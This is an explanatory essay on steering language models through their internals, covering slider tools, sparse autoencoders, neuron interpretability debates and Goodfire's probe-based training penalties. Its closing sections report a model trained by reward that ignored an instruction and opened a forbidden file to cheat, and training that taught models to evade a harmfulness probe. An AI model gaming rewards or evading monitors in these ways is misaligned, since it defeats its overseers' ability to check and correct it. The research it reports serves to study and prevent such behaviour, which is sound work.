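DimSteer keeps at most three axes. Another model, Llama-3-8B, gives each axis a label of one or two words, based on drafts from its two ends. For the thunderstorm, the labels were Vividness, Sensory and Dissonance. The writer sees a slider for each label, with sample text from both ends. Moving a slider adds its axis to the writing model's activations while that model rewrites the draft, and the tool highlights what changed. If a control is missing, the writer can type its name, and DimSteer builds a direction for it from contrasting examples.

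PCA finds whatever varies most, which could be length or layout instead of style. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, tested this by asking eight people which "magic sliders" they would want for 20 prompts. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8 percent of the top two axes from activations matched a quality that somebody had requested, counting loose matches such as "snarkiness" for "sarcasm". When they instead applied PCA to a separate model's numerical summaries of the drafts' text, only 38.4 percent matched, and many of the axes reflected length or shared vocabulary, so the activations seem to help. But on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, an older model, only 35.3 percent of the axes from activations matched, apparently because formatting varied more than style.

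The method also can't find a quality that all 30 drafts share. If every draft opens with the same cliché, no axis will represent it, but a writer who notices it can ask for its removal in one sentence.

### Sixteen people compare the tools

In the *DimSteer* study, 16 people revised five short texts twice, once with prompts alone and once with sliders. Four texts were the same for everyone: the thunderstorm, a description of a night market, a message celebrating a product launch and an urgent request for help with a system crash. Each participant chose the fifth. Both tools used the same model, and half of the participants started with prompts while the other half started with sliders. DimSteer normally also accepts prompts, but Mallavarapu and Gu told participants to rely on the sliders in the slider condition.

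| Measure | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median, out of 7) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success (median, out of 7) | 6 | 6 |
| Mean time per task (minutes) | 5.72 | 3.22 |
| Revisions per task (median) | 3.5 | 4.5 |

All 16 writers worked faster with sliders and found them less mentally demanding. They also made more revisions with sliders, so each revision must have taken less time. They may have finished sooner partly because three sliders give a writer fewer things to try than a chat box does. The writers worked until they were satisfied, yet their times ranged only from 3.0 to 3.5 minutes with sliders and from 5.3 to 6.2 minutes with prompts. Such uniform times are surprising and a good reason to repeat the study. Nobody else rated the finished texts, so equal success means only that the writers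 were about equally satisfied.

Sliders had an advantage over prompts on effort, but little on control. Nine participants felt more in control with sliders and seven with prompts. They split evenly, eight to eight, on which tool they would rather use for their own writing. Those who preferred prompts liked that they could explain exactly what they wanted, and several participants wanted both tools together. The ban on prompting probably made DimSteer feel more restrictive than it normally would.

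Participants also doubted that a slider changed only what its label described. Their median rating on this question was 4.5 out of 7, not reliably above the neutral 4. Thirteen used the highlighted comparison to check what a slider had done. A user can catch a side effect this way in a single paragraph, but checking makes sliders less easy to use and would take much longer in a 20-page report.

### Would they have thought of it themselves?

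All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted. Fifteen said they would not have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt, and one was neutral. This is the most direct support for the argument about recognition. However, participants had already seen the changes when they guessed whether they would have thought of them.

Other evidence suggests that these guesses were too pessimistic. Mallavarapu and Gu later showed the labels for the four shared texts to eight other people, who believed they would have thought of 52.1 percent of them unaided. In the earlier test, people asked to invent sliders matched most of the axes. An axis counted as matched if anyone in the group had requested it, so any one person could still have missed it. But several of DimSteer's labels, including Formality, Enthusiasm, Urgency and Directness, are ordinary words for changes people often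 request.

The participants also stated what they wanted to change before they saw the sliders, and some of their statements would have worked as prompts. One person wanted "more seriousness" in a work message and then recognised Formality as what they had meant. Another wanted a message to be "more straight to the point" and chose Directness. Even the person who said of the Dissonance slider, "I couldn't think of how to describe it", had already asked for a storm that felt more intense and uncomfortable. The best example of someone without a clear wish is a participant who was confused about what to ask for, but picked out Vividness and Sensory as worth trying once those sliders appeared. Mallavarapu and Gu report these cases as examples and don't count how often each kind occurred.

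### Does the gain come from the internals or from the slider?

Unlike a chat box, DimSteer suggests changes, lets people make them with a slider and carries them out by steering activations. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that their main study can't separate the effects of these three differences. A writer who sees the label "Dissonance" could also type "more dissonance" into a prompt, but the study didn't test an ordinary chat box with the same labels beside it.

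Malleable Prompting, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, introduced, has sliders but no activation steering. A user writes a prompt, selects a phrase such as "funny" and turns it into a slider. Before choosing each token, the software computes its probability without the phrase, p₀, and with it, p₁. It then exaggerates or reduces the difference:

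log p = log p₀ + λ(log p₁ − log p₀)

The slider sets λ to one of seven values from 0 to 3, and the software rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and "funny" raises the probability of the joking one from 10 to 20 percent. Its probability is then 10 percent at λ = 0, 20 percent at 1, 36 percent at 2 and 56 percent at 3. The slider changes only the strength of the effect that the phrase describes. A phrase like "3 paragraphs" gets a different control that rewrites the number in the prompt, so Malleable Prompting avoids the trouble that single steering directions have with exact quantities.

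Zhang and colleagues compared the sliders with instructions that state a level, such as "formality: 2/7". An AI judge rated how strongly each text showed the requested quality. Ideally, the rating would rise by 1 for each step on the seven-point scale. It rose by 0.61 on average with sliders and 0.32 with instructions. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters, but the difference fits the user study, in which 11 of the 12 people described difficulty expressing degree in words. One of them had wanted to cut a text by half, but it shrank to a fifth.

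In that study, each participant used Malleable Prompting for one task and an ordinary chat for another, both with Qwen3-8B. One task was to reproduce three versions of an email, and the other was to reproduce three versions of an explanation. Raters who didn't know which tool had produced a text checked it against four requirements, such as the right tone and audience. Texts made with Malleable Prompting met 3.61 requirements on average, and those made with the chat met 3.31. Participants rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with Malleable Prompting and 4.08 with the chat. This preference was much clearer than the nine-to-seven split for DimSteer.

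The two ratings show that people can get finer control, and feel more in control, without anyone changing the model's activations. They don't show that sliders work better through a prompt, because they come from different questions and tasks. Some of the gain may also have come from the tool's other features, since it highlighted the words that each control had affected and kept a map of earlier versions. Eight participants still preferred plain prompts for simple, well-defined tasks.

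Asking people to match a given text mostly tests whether they can convey a quality they can see, and much less whether they can discover what they want. Malleable Prompting supports discovery with a separate button that has a language model add suggested preferences to a bare prompt. All 12 participants valued the button. Recognizing a wish therefore doesn't depend on activations either, since a model can propose options in words.

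To test whether the internals might still supply better suggestions, Mallavarapu and Gu asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI chatbot, to propose three controls for each of the four shared texts. The same eight people who had judged the labels compared each set with DimSteer's three controls for that text, side by side and without knowing where either set came from. They preferred DimSteer's set 21 times and the chatbot's 11 times.

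People found the chatbot's individual suggestions useful slightly more often than DimSteer's, 84.4 percent of the time against 81.3. But they said 29.2 percent of DimSteer's labels were useful ideas they would not have thought of, compared with 16.7 percent of the chatbot's. This is modest evidence for looking inside the model. The 32 choices came from only eight people, and some labels were close to synonyms, such as DimSteer's "Sensory" and the chatbot's "Sensory Detail". People judged only the labels and never moved a slider, so the test does not show which controls worked.

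### Luxury, budget and the eye test

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied preferences about content instead of style. Their 14 participants asked for gift ideas for a friend, things to do in Paris, restaurants in San Francisco and recipes to prepare in advance. In each task, the model could be steered along one preference, such as budget to luxury for the gift. Each participant did a different task with each of four chatbots, all based on Gemma-2-9B. The first could only be prompted. The second had a slider from −100 to 100. The third showed pairs of answers before the conversation and set the steering strength from the user's choices. The fourth adjusted the strength during the conversation according to how dissatisfied the user's messages sounded.

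Before the tasks, participants rated their own preferences on a scale of 1 to 10. Bo and colleagues compared each answer with restaurant and shop reviews to estimate how far it leaned toward, for example, luxury, then correlated these estimates with the ratings. The correlation was 0.59 for the chatbot that offered pairs, 0.46 for the slider, 0.14 for the chatbot that learned from messages and 0.03 for prompting alone.

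Those figures probably make steering look better than it is. People who have just rated their taste for luxury can easily set a slider to match, whereas someone who is only chatting may never mention it. Many participants also changed their minds during the task, and an answer that followed the new wish would count as a mismatch. Participants rated the slider about as highly as prompting on likelihood of use, satisfaction, control and how well they expected the chatbot to remember their preferences. Only the chatbot with pairs was rated higher than prompting, on satisfaction and expected memory, and participants always used prompting first, before they had any practice.

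Bo and colleagues also compared prompting with each person's favourite among the three steered chatbots, and the favourite was rated clearly higher. This comparison is biased, because the highest of three ratings will usually exceed a single rating even if all four chatbots are equally good. The split between favourites is more informative, with six people preferring the slider, five the chatbot that learned from messages, and three the one with pairs.

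Choosing between two options relies on recognition more than a slider does, because the user needs neither a number nor a label. One participant compared it to an optician asking whether lens A or lens B is clearer. Another objected to setting a preference directly, saying that the user and the model probably define its label differently. Choices between pairs could also be misleading. One participant's choices set the chatbot strongly toward budget gifts, but he then asked it for diamond studs and designer options.

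### The people and texts these studies leave out

The studies had 16, 12 and 14 participants, plus the eight people who judged labels. Most of those who used the tools were experienced with chatbots. In the *DimSteer* study, 13 of the 16 used AI for writing every day. People who have little experience with prompting or who write in a second language might gain more from sliders. One participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues, a non-native English speaker, said they might not know what result they wanted. None of the studies tested these groups separately.

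The models were also small, with 4 to 9 billion weights, so these studies may exaggerate how hard it is to get a change of tone from the larger chatbots most people use. The texts were short, and most of the choices were matters of taste, where a writer can compare two versions and prefer one. Recognition is less reliable when the user can't see the difference that matters. If DimSteer compared 30 plans for moving a database, its sliders might range from brief to detailed or from cautious to quick, but a plan at either end could include a step that would lose data and still look reasonable.

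## How much of a capable model can people name and adjust?

A slider works only if there is something inside the model for it to adjust. DimSteer looked for at most three axes per request, which is enough for revising a paragraph about a thunderstorm. Controlling a capable model mainly through its internals requires adjusting a much larger share of whatever drives its behaviour.

People may be unable to adjust a concept in a model because their tools haven't found a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues searched their largest SAE for features matching the boroughs of London. They found features for about 60 percent of the boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them when asked. The tools may also find a pattern that people have no word for, such as a chess program's way of judging positions that no player has described. Or a feature may have a sensible name but do something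 else when turned up, like the gender-bias feature that changed Claude 3 Sonnet's age-bias score more than its gender-bias score. Steering tests can detect this last failure directly. The other two are harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of a model's concepts to check against.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained left up to 35 percent of the variation in activations unexplained, and natural language autoencoders leave a similar remainder. A 2024 experiment at OpenAI suggests that this remainder affects a model's performance and isn't just noise. Researchers trained an SAE with 16 million units on GPT-4, then replaced the model's original activations with the SAE's reconstructions. With this change, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

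A larger dictionary finds more concepts, but with diminishing returns. Templeton and colleagues found that whether an SAE had a feature for a concept depended largely on how often the concept appeared in the training text, so rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. Anthropic estimated that finding all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features this way would take far more computation than training the model did. This is a problem for control because some of the behaviour people most want to prevent, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a database, is rare.

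There may not be a single complete list of a model's features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from the same model, changing only the random starting values. SAEs with about 131,000 units, trained on a feed-forward step in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. One SAE might have a single unit for contracts, for example, while another has separate units for leases and employment contracts. Either could reconstruct the activations well and give people a usable way to adjust the model. So a finding that half of the features have names would apply to one SAE's way of dividing up the model, and the share might be different for another SAE. The type of SAE that Templeton and colleagues used, which penalises active units, was more consistent across training runs than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of units active.

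SAE quality scores can also be good when a model has learned nothing. Researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and the usual measures, including automatic scores for how well a label matches a unit's activity, were broadly similar to those for trained models. One possible reason is that the structure is already in the text. A random network scrambles the word "baseball" the same way each time it occurs, so an SAE can still assign the word a unit, and the label "baseball" will fit that unit well even though no later layer uses the unit for anything. The researchers don't dispute that some features in trained models reflect learned computation, but a good average score isn't evidence of how many do. A fairer test compares each score with the score from an untrained network.

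The labels researchers give to features often look less exact on closer inspection. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God". It might turn out to be active on anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to God. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has acknowledged that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", as quoted in Dean Ball's newsletter *Hyperdimensional*.

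### Reading the neurons themselves

Researchers turned to SAEs because a model's own neurons seemed unreadable. The feed-forward step in each layer has thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from a token's activation, multiplies a fixed pattern by that number and adds the result back to the activation. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The standard explanation was superposition. A network with more concepts than neurons would use the same neuron for several unrelated concepts, which does little harm if they rarely occur together.

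Nick Cammarata helped to establish that explanation while working at OpenAI. In October 2026, as a researcher at Goodfire, he published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the explanation was mostly wrong. The essay returns to the best-known example, a neuron in the image-recognition model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes reduce its activation. According to the Head Topics article *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share.

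Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron extends its response to cases related to the original one, and then to cases related to those. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were grouped at random. Recursive generalization connects such cases through a chain of relations that a researcher can hope to trace, unlike superposition, which would group them because they are unrelated.

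Some neurons respond to mixtures that make sense once someone traces the connection. Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The decoded addresses and the translated Bengali both contained words beginning with "pr". But a determined reader can find a connection between almost any set of things. Ball explains the essay with an invented neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, all of which Italy produces. An explanation that accounts only for the examples used to form it could be clever but wrong. If the Italian explanation is right, the neuron should also respond to other Italian products.

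The results for image models are stronger. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model with the same size and training data, but added architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car. He did not find that individual neurons in the smaller versions responded to unrelated things.

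### Ninety percent of what?

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. Neurons in models like this one compute

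n = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the incoming activation and g and u are two lists of learned numbers. SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. If g · x is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86. When u · x is 2, the neuron's value is then about 5.7, and when u · x is −2, it is about −5.7. The neuron adds its pattern to the activation in the first case and subtracts it in the second, so the two ends can respond to different texts and have opposite effects.

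Counting poles separately is reasonable, but if 90 percent of poles have a single meaning, it doesn't follow that 90 percent of neurons do. A neuron that responds to legal terms at one pole and cookery at the other has two meanings, yet each of its poles would count as having one. If each pole had a 90 percent chance of having a single meaning, independently of the other, only 81 percent of neurons would have a single meaning at each pole.

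The figure also depends on how much of a neuron's activity the audit includes. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. An audit that counts only strong activity would find one subject, while one that includes weak activity might find several. He says the share changes with this threshold and with what one regards as "one thing", and that he included a number mainly because early readers wanted something concrete. In small samples, counting only strong activity, he puts the share that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97 percent.

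News reports often set the 90 percent beside a figure of 1.7 percent from 2023, which came from a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, but the two figures measure different things. In that project, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, and a model then used the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 percent. Whether a neuron has one main job is a looser question. "Responds to the *Titanic*" could correctly describe a neuron's job and still predict its exact value on each word of a passage poorly.

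Cammarata has since gone back to GPT-2 XL and now finds that about 70 percent of neurons in a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

| Model and year of test | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Explanation captures over half of the neuron's variance | 1.7% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neuron has one main meaning | about 70% of 500 neurons |
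| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Pole has one main job, perhaps with related offshoots | about 90% of poles |

The first two rows cover the same model, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent comes entirely from better tools and a different criterion. Only the rise from 70 to 90 percent could reflect a newer and larger model, and the switch from neurons to poles may explain part of it.

### How other researchers replied

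Some readers were ecstatic about the essay. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the replies on his blog thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who thought people might remember it as "a major moment in scientific history". Mowshowitz calls it a solid contribution that is overstated in places, and notes that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable. He also reports one reader's observation that most of the strongest enthusiasm came from people outside the field, while interpretability researchers were calling the essay fine.

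Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought it was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still seemed to him to have more than one meaning, IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

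Hilton's figure and Cammarata's differ by a factor of nearly ten thousand, but both could be fair. Cammarata's is about naming each neuron's main job, whereas Hilton seems to have in mind an account of how the neurons together produce the model's behaviour. Cammarata thinks that work should come next and that it gets easier as more neurons are explained, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. He calls his most optimistic claim, that this may be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

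Even without superposition, a single neuron can respond to several concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes how this happens when concepts lie at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and two concepts, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Two dimensions have enough room for both concepts, yet each neuron responds to both. Turning up the first neuron by 1 would raise the reading on each concept by 0.71. Researchers therefore have to test the neurons themselves to show that they are the right units, because evidence against superposition isn't enough.

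### Predicting a neuron from its description

Goodfire published such tests on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for any one token. They first switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations each time the model ran. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 percent. So most of the neurons' contribution comes from a small number of strong activations, which are also the easiest for people to describe.

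AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, so a description can do well on this test and still be too broad to serve as an alarm. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of passage. Out of 100,000 passages, it would flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and 4,995 that don't, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be right.

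The other two tests were harder. In one, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions. They then replaced the neuron's strong activations with values that a model had guessed token by token from the description. The guesses repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired in this way. In the other test, a model used a description to write new text, which could make neurons more active than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens had. This partly answers the worry about ingenious explanations, because an explanation that merely fitted old examples would be unlikely to produce stronger activations than those examples did.

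The team also grouped each neuron's activity by which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use it. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest. Some were truly polysemantic, but they usually had only a few roles. These results are more careful and more modest than the essay's. Goodfire's own researchers, including Cammarata, ran the tests, and the company sells interpretability tools, so confirmation from another laboratory would be valuable.

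Some related support comes from work by Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They found that circuits, which are sets of connected units that together carry out a task, could be about as small when made of neurons as when made of SAE features. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the keys", about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice. In questions like "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", small groups of neurons handled single steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and adjusting those neurons changed the answer.

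Arora and Wu also led the AxBench study, in which SAE features performed poorly at steering models, so they had no obvious reason to favor adjusting internal features. But these tasks are far simpler than moving a database, and each has one right answer, which makes the relevant neurons easier to find.

### Does capability help?

A more capable model usually has more parts to explain. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, while Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million. But Cammarata argues that size can also make each part easier to understand, because neurons in larger models track narrower concepts. One neuron he describes tracks the righteous feeling of finding that a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. That feeling is oddly specific but recognisable. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, including the open model Kimi K3. Results from image models suggest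 that design matters as much as size, since InceptionV1 became readable without getting bigger.

Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that newer, larger models were easier to steer. They extracted directions for 512 concepts, in groups such as fears, moods, kinds of expert, famous people and favourite places. The directions also carried over between human languages, and the team could combine them. On AxBench, by contrast, difference of means had steered a 9-billion-weight model no better than a 2-billion-weight one. The *Science* study used a more elaborate way of finding directions, and its concepts included many personas and moods, broad qualities of a kind that had also suited steering in other comparisons.

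All 512 concepts came from a list that people had written beforehand. The study suggests that steering models toward familiar concepts may work better as models improve. It can't show whether people are finding a growing share of what the models contain, since a model could become easier to steer toward "fear of insects" while acquiring thousands of concepts that nobody has listed.

### Concepts without a human name

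AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to imitate. It became far stronger than any person, so some of what it learned might well be new to chess players. Lisa Schut and colleagues set out to find such knowledge and teach it. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a weaker alternative, and looked for a direction v that satisfied

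v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ is an activation from the better line and z⁻ the matching one from the worse line. A direction that passes this test over many positions may represent an idea that AlphaZero uses to choose its moves.

The team then kept only the candidate concepts that could be taught and were new. They tested whether a concept could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept if the weaker version then chose the stronger program's moves more often. They tested whether it was new by measuring whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept's direction better than patterns from human games could.

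Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and finally tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The sample was small, and some of the gain could have come from practice alone. Still, the result makes it plausible that people can learn a concept they have no word for. The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess players often do, without needing a definition. A control for adjusting the same concept inside a model would be hard to label, and its user might need to study similar examples before knowing when to use it.

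John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that humans and models divide the world differently, so existing words will often miss what a model represents. They proposed coining new ones. Their method adds one token to the model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, using examples of the behaviour the word should mean. All the model's other weights stay fixed. A person can then use the word in an ordinary sentence, for example to ask for a certain kind of answer. This is still control by written instruction, but the word's meaning comes from training.

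The first demonstrations were a word that controlled the length of an answer and another that made answers more varied. Hewitt and colleagues later trained words for flattery, incorrect answers and some of the concepts from AxBench, and trained several words together. They also asked the model to define its new words, then tested the definitions by putting them into prompts in place of the words. Some definitions produced the same behaviour. The team also found existing words that seem unrelated to a human reader but have a similar effect on the model, which they call machine-only synonyms.

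These synonyms are good evidence that models and people can use the same word differently. But most of the tests gave a new name to something people already understood, such as flattery or length, which shows that a new word can convey a human concept to a model. Coverage would improve in the opposite case, where a new word helps people learn to use a concept that a model has but nobody has thought of. The chess study comes closer to that, although it taught the concepts with positions instead of words.

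### Explained neurons and controlled behaviour

Even if people did know what 90 percent of a model's neurons do, they would not necessarily be able to control 90 percent of its behaviour, because most behaviour depends on many neurons at once. Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 neurons, and each has a 90 percent chance of having a known job. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 are known is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. At 97 percent per neuron, it is still only about 54 percent. Real neurons aren't independent, and people can often control something without understanding every part of it, but the example shows how quickly small gaps in knowledge of individual neurons can add up.

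Nanda objects that correct labels for individual neurons may not reveal what the neurons do together. In his deliberately absurd example, the neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and far more groups of three or more. Researchers can avoid checking them all by tracing circuits, which means starting from a behaviour and working back to the neurons that matter for it, but they have to think of the behaviour first.

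Averages can also hide rare but important errors. If a model's loss was 2.00, the 2.9 percent rise that Tigges and colleagues measured would bring it to about 2.06. That could mean that every correct token became about 6 percent less likely, or that one token in 100 became about 330 times less likely and the rest were unaffected. The second case would be much worse if that one token was the "not" in an agent's note about which files to delete. The variation that an SAE explains has the same limitation, because a rare but important signal adds very little to the total.

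A neuron's name may not reliably predict the effect of turning it up, a problem Anthropic also found with SAE features. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a searchable website, records how a language model answered "Who are you?" when each of 442,368 neurons was pushed alone, first up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. It seems unlikely that tens of thousands of neurons deal mainly with the model's identity. Many of them probably do something else in ordinary use, and changed the answer because the push took the model out of its usual state.

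Deception is one of the behaviors people would most like to reduce, but in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata doubts that a single adjustable feature controls it. Cammarata expects deception to consist of smaller parts that nobody will know about without looking inside the model. Some of those parts may also serve honest purposes. For example, a model has to track what someone doesn't know to deceive them, but it needs the same ability to explain something to a beginner.

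## Is a dial more honest than an instruction?

An agent told to ask before spending more than $500 might not ask, even if it understands the instruction. A feature dial can seem more honest because it changes the model's activations directly and doesn't depend on obedience. But "honest" could mean that the control works whether or not the model complies, that it shows what the model is really doing, or that outsiders can see what control someone has applied. A control can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

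### Told not to look

Training rewards can override a clear instruction. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested this at Goodfire with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about 9 billion weights. In a number puzzle called Countdown, the model had to read some numbers from a file and combine them to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range that contained the target. The researchers told the model in the prompt not to open a second file, which contained the target itself.

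The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. A solution on attempt n earned

r = 0.8 + 0.2/n

so the model got 1 for solving the puzzle at the first attempt, 0.9 at the second, and nothing for failing. Opening the forbidden file made a perfect score easy. There was also a permitted way to get one, because the target was always the lowest number in the range, and the model could learn that.

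Before training, the model opened the file in about 15 percent of its runs. Within ten rounds of training, it opened the file every time and no longer solved any puzzle honestly.

Fel and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty based on the model's internals. In one version, they trained a probe to distinguish the activations at forbidden file requests from those at permitted ones. In another, they used a difference-of-means direction computed from honest and cheating solutions to unrelated programming tasks. For each run, the software took the highest reading, M, at any token, compared it with the other runs in the same group of 32, and deducted the result from the reward:

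s = (M − group mean) / group standard deviation

r′ = r − 0.4s

The factor of 0.4 shrinks when the runs in a group earn similar rewards. Suppose two runs both earn 1. The run that opened the file has a reading 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so its reward falls to 0.4, while the honest run has a reading 0.5 standard deviations below the mean, so its reward rises to 1.2.

The team also tested the trained models on 512 chess puzzles, with a forbidden file that contained the best move. None of the models had trained on the chess task.

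| Training on Countdown | Countdown: opened file | Countdown: solved honestly | Chess: opened file | Chess: solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty read from the model in training | near 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty read from a separate, frozen model | near 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 71% |

Without any of this training, the model opened the chess file 30 percent of the time and solved 26 percent of the puzzles honestly. So the penalty more than undid the effect of the ordinary reward, and it also worked in a different game. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect.

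The experiment doesn't show that a probe was necessary. Opening a file leaves a record in the model's commands, so the team could have penalized it without looking at any activations, but they didn't test this. They tried removing the offending runs from the training data, which worked in only one of three attempts. The comparison was also unequal, because training rewarded the model for disobeying the instruction, while the probe's penalty was part of the reward. An instruction backed by a reward for following it might have done as well.

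The penalty also differs from the feature dials discussed so far because it uses the model's internals during training to change its weights, and nobody adjusts anything when the model runs. Booth reports in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the tests used models roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Fel told Booth that Goodfire expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly. Naomi Saphra, an outside researcher at Boston University, said the technique "could be a breakthrough", but that its practical use would depend partly on whether the improvements justify the work of finding and interpreting the patterns.

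### Learning to satisfy the probe

People use probes to monitor models, but training a model against a probe may make the probe useless for monitoring. If the reward falls whenever the probe's reading rises, training could stop the bad behaviour, or it could change the activations so that the same behaviour no longer raises the reading. The second outcome doesn't require the model to intend to hide anything, because training favours whatever change lowers the penalty. Fel and colleagues therefore call it circumvention. Booth reports that this risk has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers.

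How the probe's score enters training makes a large difference. The software can treat the score as a fixed number attached to each run, and training then makes low-scoring runs more likely. Or it can calculate how to change the weights so that the same text would score lower, which gives training a direct way to lower the score without changing what the model writes.

On Countdown, both methods stopped the model from opening the file. But when training could change the activations directly, the original probe's accuracy at recognising forbidden requests fell from 98 to 57 percent, not much better than guessing. With the other methods it stayed between 87 and 90 percent. In every case, a new linear probe trained on the changed activations reached 97 or 98 percent.

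A longer experiment on harmful answers produced a worse failure. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, directly through a probe for harmfulness. After 400 rounds, the original probe rated a harmful answer as more harmful than a safe one only 30 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. A new linear probe ranked the pairs correctly 83 to 87 percent of the time.

Taking the score from a frozen copy of the model protected the original probe, since training couldn't alter the copy's activations, but training could still change the text that the copy received. After long training, the probe still worked, but the model had become much less useful. It answered harmful requests with moralising monologues or chains of refusal phrases, which scored as harmless, and it answered only 40 percent of the safe requests in one test.

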